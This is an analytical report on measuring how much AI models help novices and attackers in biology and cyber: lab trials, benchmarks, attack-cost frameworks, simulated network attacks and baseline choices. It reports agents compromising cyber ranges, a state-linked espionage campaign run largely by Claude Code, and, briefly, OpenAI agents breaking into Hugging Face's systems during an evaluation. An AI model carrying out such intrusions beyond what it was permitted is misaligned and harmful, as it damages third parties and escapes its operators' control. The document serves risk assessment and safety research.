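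People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. This is weak evidence about whether the models helped, because people who are stuck have more reason to ask questions, and a heavy user who failed might have failed sooner without help.

### Newer models give better answers

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had serious consequences in the trial. The 2026 models also cope much better with badly written prompts than the 2025 models did, which matters because novices write many such prompts. Torres has observed that newer models seem less prone to inventing plausible but faulty DNA sequences. On this basis, Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

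The expectation is plausible, but putting old questions to new models tests only the models. A novice with a 2026 model would ask different questions, respond to different answers and perhaps choose a different approach. They could also reject good advice, as some of Zhang and colleagues' participants seem to have done, or follow it but make a manual error. Starting with the questions that older models got wrong would also tend to make newer models look better, even if they make new mistakes elsewhere.

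Newer benchmarks also don't directly measure whether models improve results in the laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether models can plan cloning experiments and checks the plans with a simulator, acknowledges this limitation. The simulator cannot reproduce all the variation in materials and handling. Each model also gets a single request, whereas a scientist would usually ask follow-up questions and revise the plan after a failure.

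Better advice therefore makes the next trial more likely to find an effect, but we can't tell from this how large the effect would be. The 29 people who had received or found a workable design give some indication, since 17 of them still did not produce what they were asked to make.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

People disagree about whether such failures are reassuring. If laboratory skill takes years to acquire and a model cannot supply it, better advice will not put biological weapons within a novice's reach. The need for skill is a much weaker protection if a novice can acquire it with a few months of practice.

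Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. A scientist has to recognize why a delicate experiment failed and know how to fix the next one, and cannot learn that from a textbook alone. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, says that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

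The cloning results fit her argument. Participants could send samples for sequencing and learn within a day whether they had assembled the right DNA, yet 27 people still used a wrong combination in their final attempt. But bad advice will remain a problem only if models keep giving it, because a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones does much better when nearly all the answers are good.

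Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that biological materials spoil, equipment drifts out of adjustment, and someone working in secret cannot call a repair technician or ask a colleague what looks wrong. She also argues that the chances of success at each step multiply. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give the whole project a chance of about 0.8%, and a model that made one step certain would only raise that to 1.6%.

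The same arithmetic is less reassuring if a model helps a little with every step. Raising each chance from 50% to 60% would raise the overall chance to 2.8%, more than three times as high. Olvera would reply that models help mainly with research and planning, while most of the steps are physical. The cell-culture result is some evidence against separating the two so sharply, because cell culture was a hands-on task and the one where models gave the clearest benefit.

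Multiplying also assumes that people who succeed at one step are no more likely than others to succeed at the next. In the Active Site trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who managed both virus production and cloning had completed all three core tasks. If those two successes had been independent, about four people across both groups would have managed both, but nine did. Some people are better at laboratory work, and their chances of completing every step are higher than you would calculate from average success rates.

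SecureBio researchers argue that the barrier is overstated. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, drawing with their co-authors on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, object that "tacit knowledge" covers everything from using a pipette to the judgement of a specialist. They separate the skills by how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
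|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, because developing it often takes years of practice and access to mentors, but they deny that the simplest routes to misuse require it. As evidence that basic skills are widespread, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems.

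Those students learned with teachers, colleagues and working equipment, so the numbers are weak evidence about a person working alone. The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants had no instruction in the techniques. About four-fifths of them learned to pipette to the required standard, and more than half kept their cells alive, even in the internet group. This supports Jia and colleagues' estimates for the easier skills. But only about 15% of participants produced the virus, even though the laboratory provided its DNA and all the equipment they needed.

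It is still unclear which of these skills a dangerous project would need. Active Site's tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the stages into one continuous project. The virus they made was also harmless. Hindustan Times notes that making components of a weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, so both sides have to extrapolate from safe substitutes.

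### What smaller laboratory studies add

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also produced results in favour of models, but it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and his co-authors randomly assigned employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, participants had to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it.

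| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ratio is 3 in the first row and 1.3 and 1.5 in the other two. With five people in each group, none of these ratios is strong evidence of an effect. Even if o1 had no effect, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

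Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. For participants with the model, this help could include writing a better prompt. The pilot therefore can't show how either group would have done without the experts.

The study is mainly useful for what the researchers observed. In early runs, they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling participants to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Using o1 seemed to solve this problem, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

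The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their task had been too easy to reveal uplift, and recommended tasks that hardly anyone can complete without a model. But Active Site's experience shows that a task can also be too hard. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, a trial can't detect a moderate benefit either. The Los Alamos researchers also proposed dividing the work into segments that each participant attempts even after failing the previous one. This would help because an early mistake wouldn't hide what the person could do later.

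The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems, is more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts who use models are almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those who use only the internet. It also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model.

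These findings are compatible with Active Site's. The fivefold figure is for writing a procedure, which is closer to the planning trials than to bench work. The statement that novices can succeed with a model doesn't show uplift without a control group's success rate, since five people in Active Site's internet group also succeeded.

No laboratory trial with models from 2026, or with experienced biologists, appears to have been published yet. The lack of trials with experienced biologists may matter more. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might have a better chance of benefiting than novices. They are more likely to notice bad advice. Anthropic's trials with experts found gains in written protocols, which leaves open whether those experts would have got better results in a laboratory.

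Trials with experts are harder to run. Righetti points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when the research is new, and that work closer to real misuse needs stricter oversight.

### How quickly the results age

Righetti counted four new frontier models released during the trial. Active Site gave participants two new models as they appeared, but one arrived in the final week. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models most participants had relied on were no longer the strongest available. The estimate of 1.42 applies to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training. It could be too low today, either because models have improved or because users may have more training.

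The control group's results will stay useful for longer. Nobody knew how many novices could do this work with the internet alone, and forecasters had guessed nearly twice the true figure. Researchers now have a much better idea of the baseline when they choose a sample size, or a main outcome that more people reach. Even this result could become outdated as AI summaries become a normal part of web search and fewer people can realistically work without AI.

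Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean. Companies could keep testing each new model with benchmarks between trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which suggests that trials and benchmarks differ less in cost than people often assume. He thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than cost.

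A trial with enough statistical power would cost more. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a 500-person trial would cost about $6 million. Righetti says most costs are fixed, so the true figure should be lower. Testing several models in the same trial would spread the cost further, but each extra group also needs enough people for a useful comparison.

On a six-monthly schedule, companies would also release some models before anyone had tested them in a laboratory. Righetti thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can still tighten the safeguards, but not for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, and Hindustan Times expected the models to improve again before the results came out.

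## What does uplift mean in cyber, where a model can act alone?

In the Active Site trial, many people who had a workable design still failed at the laboratory bench. A cyberattack, by contrast, takes place on computers, so a model can carry out much of it as well as advise on it. To do that, the model needs software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide on its next step. A model set up this way is called an agent.

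Agents change what a trial has to compare. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did worse than the models alone, probably in part because they overruled good answers. Someone who gives an agent one instruction and waits has fewer chances to do that. For a novice, uplift then becomes:

uplift = P(agent succeeds when the novice starts it) − P(novice succeeds with baseline resources)

If novices almost never succeed by themselves, a novice's uplift from an agent is nearly equal to the agent's own success rate.

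The formula is less useful for skilled attackers, who might have succeeded anyway. The model may hardly change their chance of success but still save them weeks of work.

An attacker without a model also has other ways to carry out an attack. Free and commercial software already automates many routine steps, and people with little skill have long run attack code written by better programmers. Attackers can hire a specialist if they have the money, or take the time to learn the skills themselves. A model that writes working code for a well-known flaw adds little for someone who can download the same code, but a lot for someone who would otherwise have to pay an expert.

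### Trials of people using chatbots

Meta ran an early human trial in cyber for the release of its open-weight model Llama 3 405B. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how 62 employee volunteers attacked simulated computer systems. Half were experts in offensive security. The other half, whom the researchers called novices, had technical backgrounds but were not security experts.

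Participants first spent an hour on one challenge, using search engines but no language model. They then spent an hour using Llama 3 on a different challenge of similar difficulty. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took.

| | Phases completed with Llama 3 | Average time per phase with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 minutes 12 seconds less |
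| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 minute 44 seconds less |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge. One expert wrote that the AI was as bad at these exercises as they were.

Because everyone worked without the model first, some of the novices' improvement could have come from an hour of practice. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and list problems that would have hidden a benefit, such as participants running late for meetings during the second hour. If half the volunteers had started with the model, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of practice.

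Meta also tested Llama 3 as an agent. In 85 runs against a deliberately vulnerable computer, every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. In 2024, the model did badly alone and added little to what people could do, so a developer would have reached much the same conclusion by measuring either one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later commissioned a larger trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks, between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of them access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

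Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, and most uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technically experienced participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more. If half of the participants had been novices, each arm would have had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the 18-point increase would be about 20 points.

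Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift: the model gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started, but helped them less with later questions. Onboarding uplift could still matter for public safety if many would-be attackers give up in the first hour.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and comparing only the finishers loses the benefit of random assignment. If a model helps slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, they lower the average speed of the group with AI and make the model look less helpful than it is.

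Refusals may also have hidden some uplift, as in RAND's first biology study. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-ups.

Competition results fit the idea that less skilled people gain more from AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that teams using AI had a smaller advantage over more expert human rivals, and almost none among elite teams in some kinds of challenge. But teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways.

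### The same challenges with an agent

A few months after the trial, RAND researchers gave its challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had up to eight hours. The researchers put no real knowledge of hacking in their instructions to the agent and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

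The researchers operated the agent themselves, so this was not a human uplift trial. But the earlier participants provide a baseline that most tests of agents lack. If almost nobody could finish the harder chains with the internet, and someone with no expertise can now finish them by giving an agent a simple instruction, the uplift on those chains is close to 100 percentage points.

One model used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so some of the times and costs may be lower than if it had started fresh. A novice might also struggle to install the software, though Sperisen and colleagues note that chatbots can help with that. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap. A short trial in which novices run the agent would show how much of its success they can reproduce.

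RAND replaced 2025 models with 2026 ones and also replaced chatbots with an agent, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. Still, a result about chatbots can be out of date by the time it is published. When RAND published the human trial in May 2026, with its finding of limited uplift, its researchers had already used models from April to solve the tasks that the participants couldn't.

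A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), followed one novice, who was also one of its authors. She was an undergraduate with about six years' experience in systems engineering but none in hacking, and she used an agent on five challenges from an Austrian competition. She solved four, two faster and two slower than the average for people who had tried the challenges and answered a survey. She gave up on the fifth after ten hours and about 20 attempts.

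The study had no control arm, so it can't show what she would have done without the agent. The comparison group was 29 volunteers, most of whom had some experience using AI in this work, and on some challenges only four gave usable answers. The study is best read as one case of how an agent helps someone get started. Like RAND's participants, she found that the agent mainly gave her an overview of what to try.

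For an attacker with money, the natural comparison for an AI agent is a hired specialist. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test in which professionals and AI agents looked for security weaknesses in the same live computer network, with the owner's permission. It reports that the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, compared well with the professionals at a fraction of the cost.

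The sample was too small for statistical tests, and the professionals had at most ten hours of active work for a type of job that usually takes one to two weeks. The network's staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Even so, the design can show whether someone who could hire an expert would save money by using a model, which a trial with novices can't.

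### Measuring uplift by the cost of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed using cost for all such comparisons. They argue that the main risk from advanced models in cyber is a collapse in the cost of work that used to require a lot of time, money or skill. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months.

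Their method has four stages:

1. Collect a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven typical patterns.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the parts of each attack that cost attackers the most. They used records of past breaches and estimates from experts.
3. Test models on those bottlenecks. The measures include how long the task takes, how often the model succeeds, how much skill the user needs and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets.
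4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher if the model could do more to change the economics of attacks.

The table below gives a simple example with invented numbers. The first column is for an attacker who hires specialists for everything, the second for one who buys existing software to get into the network, and the third for one who uses a model.

| Stage | Specialists only | Specialists and existing software | With the model |
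|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Getting into the network | $20,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Reaching the valuable data | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Making money from it | $4,000 | $4,000 | $3,900 |
| Total | $30,000 | $13,000 | $7,000 |

Using the model makes the attack 4.3 times cheaper than hiring specialists for everything, but only 1.9 times cheaper than using existing software. The model is the same in both cases, so a cost figure should be reported with its baseline, just as a success rate should.

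The table also shows why the DeepMind researchers concentrate on bottlenecks. A model that did only the research for free would save $1,000 out of $30,000. Even if a model did the first three stages for free, the attack would still cost $3,900, so no improvement in those stages could cut the cost by more than a factor of 7.7.

Failed attacks also cost money. If each attempt costs the full amount:

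cost per successful attack = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose that specialists succeed 30% of the time and the model only 20%. A successful attack then costs $100,000 with specialists and $35,000 with the model. The model succeeds less often, but it cuts the cost of a successful attack by almost two-thirds. If a successful attack brings in $50,000, the model also makes unprofitable attacks profitable, and people who weren't interested before may now try.

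The cost of an attack captures both ways a model can add to the threat. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the speed and scale of attacks. An amateur who couldn't have paid $30,000 gains a new ability, and a criminal group that already had the money can now attack four targets for the same amount.

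Real numbers for the table are hard to find. The researchers call the estimates of what an attacker must spend or risk at each stage subjective and dependent on context. Some risks, such as going to prison, are hard to quantify, and a model may not reduce them at all. Attackers also weigh time, money and risk differently. A teenager may not count the hours an attack takes, and a state may spend almost anything on the right target.

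The researchers' own test of Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly measured how often the model succeeded. It solved 11 of 50 challenges and only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that the models of early 2025 mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

### Simulated network attacks

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent can attack safely. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

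Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

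With so few attempts, the increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. Success on the second range is further evidence of a real improvement. It matters more that models went from never finishing such a simulation to finishing it fairly often.

These results measure absolute capability, under conditions that favour the attacker. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say how the model would do against good defences.

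The estimate of 20 human hours helps in working out uplift, but it isn't a baseline by itself. Suppose, using invented prices, that a specialist charges $100 an hour and always succeeds, so the job costs $2,000, and that each attempt by the model costs $100. At April's 30% success rate, the model needs 3.3 attempts on average, or about $330 per success. At May's 60% rate, a success costs about $170. For someone who would otherwise hire the specialist, the uplift is a sixfold saving in April and a twelvefold one in May.

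For a novice who can't afford a specialist, the relevant comparison is between having the agent and not having it. A trial could give all the novices the internet and existing attack software, give only some of them the agent, and compare the share of each group that finishes. If 1% finished without the agent and 30% with it, the uplift would be 29 percentage points. AISI has not reported such a comparison for these ranges.

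Averaging over repeated attempts also assumes that an attacker can keep trying. Real defenders may notice the first failure and block further access, in which case only the chance of succeeding on the first attempt matters.

By December 2026, AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

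The reported results include a price per success but not what a human team would charge for the same job, so a full cost comparison isn't possible. If a specialist charged $100 an hour, a rate invented for illustration, $168 would buy less than two hours of their time, so the saving is probably large. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better setup, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might improve the results. That is reasonable for this simulation, but it doesn't follow for attacks on real companies. The range had automated protection but no security staff, AISI had turned off one important defence for technical reasons, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift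 in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

### Do real incidents show uplift or only use?

Attackers already use these models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work.

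The share of work that a model does shows how much a group used it. Measuring uplift also requires knowing what the same group would have achieved without the model. If its staff would otherwise have done everything by hand, having to do only 10 to 20% of the work could let them run five to ten times as many operations. But professional hackers already automate a good deal with ordinary software, which may have been able to do the work that Claude did. A state-backed group could also have hired more people. The incident is good evidence that an agent can do this work on real networks, but weaker evidence of how much the agent added to what the group could already do.

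Hiring more people may be hard, though. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that a shortage of experts is one reason states have rarely achieved broad, lasting effects with cyberattacks, and that agents will ease this shortage. If he is right, some of the most important uplift will go to attackers who are already skilled, and trials with novices won't detect it.

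Security companies make stronger claims about amateurs. News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026) quotes Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, as saying that low-skilled attackers now have "exponentially bigger and better capabilities". The main figures behind the warning come from Unit 42's own tests, in which its staff used AI to do in three weeks the security testing that would normally take one to two years, roughly 17 to 35 times faster.

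Unit 42's staff are professionals, so the test shows how much faster AI makes experts, but not that amateurs can now match them. The company's claim about amateurs may still be true, and RAND's results with Claude Code make it more plausible. But the company also sells a service for defending against AI-assisted attacks.

Others who study incidents mostly find familiar attacks happening faster. Sophos (2026), another security company, concluded that AI is shortening attacks without producing new types, and described evidence of entirely new types as "limited rather than absent". THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported similar findings from research released around the Black Hat security conference in August.

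A model can provide uplift without inventing new methods. If it lets a thousand people carry out a well-known attack that they couldn't carry out last year, the uplift is large, even though a defender would recognize every step. A model also provides uplift if it makes attacks faster.

Known incidents are also a skewed sample of AI use in cyberattacks. Developers can't see how people use open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only months. Investigators may miss AI use that left no obvious trace.

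Investigators could get better evidence by following the same groups over time to see whether they attack more targets with the same number of people after they adopt a model. They could also look for people with no history of skilled work who suddenly carry out skilled attacks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat researchers build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity, which would make both kinds of study easier.

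### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines a Critical level for cyber. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach it.

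OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, at all levels of severity and without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

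Neither condition mentions a person, a baseline or an alternative tool. The Critical level is therefore a threshold of absolute capability, and OpenAI did not need a human trial to apply it.

OpenAI's evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

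This evidence mainly concerns the first condition. It is strong evidence that Astra can do such work at all, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and the published account doesn't specify how much the experts contributed. OpenAI had to use judgement to reach the general claim from these cases. AISI's later result on Zero Energy is more relevant to the second condition, because the models received only an objective and worked out the rest. However, the target was a simulation without human defenders.

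Astra's rating describes the model without the restrictions that ordinary users face. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The uplift for a criminal with a normal account depends on the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, on how often OpenAI catches people who keep trying, and on whether they can get what they need from another model.

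OpenAI also prepares for the danger that a model might attack something without being asked, which the concept of uplift doesn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No attacker was using the model, so we can't compare a person's performance with and without it. Marginal risk still applies, because the break-in would not have happened if the agents hadn't been running.

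### What defenders gain

The same abilities help people protect their systems. A company can have a model search its own software for flaws and fix them before anyone exploits them. AISI tried this on its own cloud systems and found faults in how it had set them up. It reports that methods involving more work by staff gave clearer and more useful results. Defenders, like attackers, may therefore get more from a model if they have skilled people.

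Defenders have some advantages because they can inspect their own code and systems openly, and developers can give them the strongest models first, as OpenAI is trying to do with Astra. This staged access is meant to preserve the lead for defenders that Kapoor and colleagues assumed in 2024, but OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to hinder legitimate security work more than it ultimately intends.

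Defenders who find a flaw still have to fix it on every machine that has it, because an attacker needs only one they missed. Haigh advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't update, which is much easier for a bank than for a small hospital. He also notes that AISI's simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

Most of the evidence on cyber uplift leaves out defenders. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with people or systems that actively fight back, though they acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. A full trial would vary both attackers' and defenders' access to the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 10% of the time when neither side has a model, 40% when only the attacker has one, and 12%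 when both do. A trial that gave the model only to attackers would show the success rate quadrupling, but the rate would rise by only a fifth against defenders who also used it. A hospital that hadn't yet adopted the model would still face a 40% chance of the attack succeeding.

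## Which baseline should a model be compared with?

How much a model adds to a cyberattack depends on whether the attacker would otherwise work alone, use existing software or hire a specialist. Every dangerous capability involves a similar choice of baseline, and the spread of AI has made that choice harder. Most trials so far have compared using a model with using the internet without AI, but someone who can't get a particular model in 2026 will usually use another.

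### Six possible baselines

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Textbooks and web search without AI | What does the model add to today's other tools? |
| The tools of a fixed past year | How much has changed since that year? |
| Today's internet, including its AI features | What does the model add for someone who searches the web in the ordinary way? |
| Models already public, including open-weight ones | What would change if the developer released this model? |
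| The developer's previous model | What does the upgrade add? |
| Help from a human expert | Can the model replace a person the user would otherwise need? |

The first two baselines differ because today's web has papers, videos and laboratory products that didn't exist a few years ago. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.) A comparison with the tools of 2021 therefore includes some changes that no model caused.

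A developer can easily compare a new model with its predecessor by running both on the same tests. The difference is a poor measure of danger, because a very dangerous model may be only slightly better than a very dangerous predecessor. The result can also depend on which earlier model counts as the predecessor.

OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, is an example. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but a different limit on what it will answer, and only organizations that OpenAI approves can use it. It refused 9.4% of questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, which makes it more permissive than Astra (29.2%) but more restrictive than the Rosalind model it replaced (1.8%).

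Rosalind also answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.3% for Astra, when refusals earned no credit. The two models have identical weights, so the extra 15 points don't come from new knowledge. They still matter to someone with access to Rosalind, because an answer a model withholds doesn't help them.

Expert help is a realistic baseline for a state or a rich criminal group. For most would-be attackers it isn't, because they would struggle to find an expert who was willing to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices succeed at a dangerous task 2% of the time alone and 30% of the time with a virologist's help, but only one novice in 100 can find a willing virologist. The success rate across all novices is then:

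0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.3%

A model that raises every novice's chance to 6% is a much worse adviser than the virologist, but it adds far more successes overall.

Companies more often use experts as a standard for the quality of a model's help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts biological and chemical capabilities into three tiers. The middle tier includes, for example, providing information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals.

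### Threefold or 1.2-fold?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 5% can do it with the best public models, and 6% could do it with a new, unreleased model.

| Baseline | Success with baseline | Success with new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 |
| Models already public | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 1.2 |

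Both ratios are correct, but the second is the right one for the company's release decision, because 5% of novices will succeed even if the company keeps its model private. Withholding the model would prevent one success in every 100 attempts. Using the threefold figure would mean blaming the release for the effects of other models, which people can use either way.

A government deciding whether to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, may want to know whether AI has made such attacks much easier. It needs the threefold figure for this. If it looked only at the figure of 1.2, it would conclude that little had changed, although the success rate has tripled since 2021.

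In both cases, the right baseline is the world that would exist if the decision went the other way, so two decision-makers can need different baselines for the same model. A regulator that can set rules for all developers might prevent most of the increase from 2% to 6%, whereas one company can prevent only the last percentage point.

A company also has some control over its own earlier models. If its last release accounts for much of the 5%, it shouldn't treat that figure as fixed. It could tighten the safeguards on that model or withdraw it, unless it has published the weights.

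The two ratios are linked, because the threefold increase is the product of what public models have already added and what the new one would add:

6% ÷ 2% = (5% ÷ 2%) × (6% ÷ 5%) = 2.5 × 1.2 = 3

If other tools have improved too, some of the 2.5 isn't due to AI. Suppose that novices using today's internet without AI would succeed 3% of the time. Then better ordinary tools raise the success rate by a factor of 1.5, and AI as a whole, including the new model, raises it by a factor of 2. A comparison with 2021 alone can't separate these two effects.

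### How small increases add up

The public-model baseline has a serious weakness because every release raises it. In the table below, each of five releases raises novices' success rate to 1.3 times what they could achieve with earlier models.

| Release | Success rate | Ratio to models already public | Ratio to the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | | |
| First | 2.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
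| Second | 3.4% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Third | 4.4% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 5.7% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Fifth | 7.4% | 1.3 | 3.7 |

If developers act only when a model at least doubles the previous model's success rate, none of the five releases leads them to act, even though together the releases multiply the rate by about 3.7. The third release would already have passed the threshold if developers had measured from the starting point.

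The result can be much worse if each step is just below the limit. Five releases that each multiplied the success rate by 1.9 would raise it from 2% to about 50%, and every developer could truthfully report that its model had less than doubled the rate.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It adds that a company could shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model without considering the consequences.

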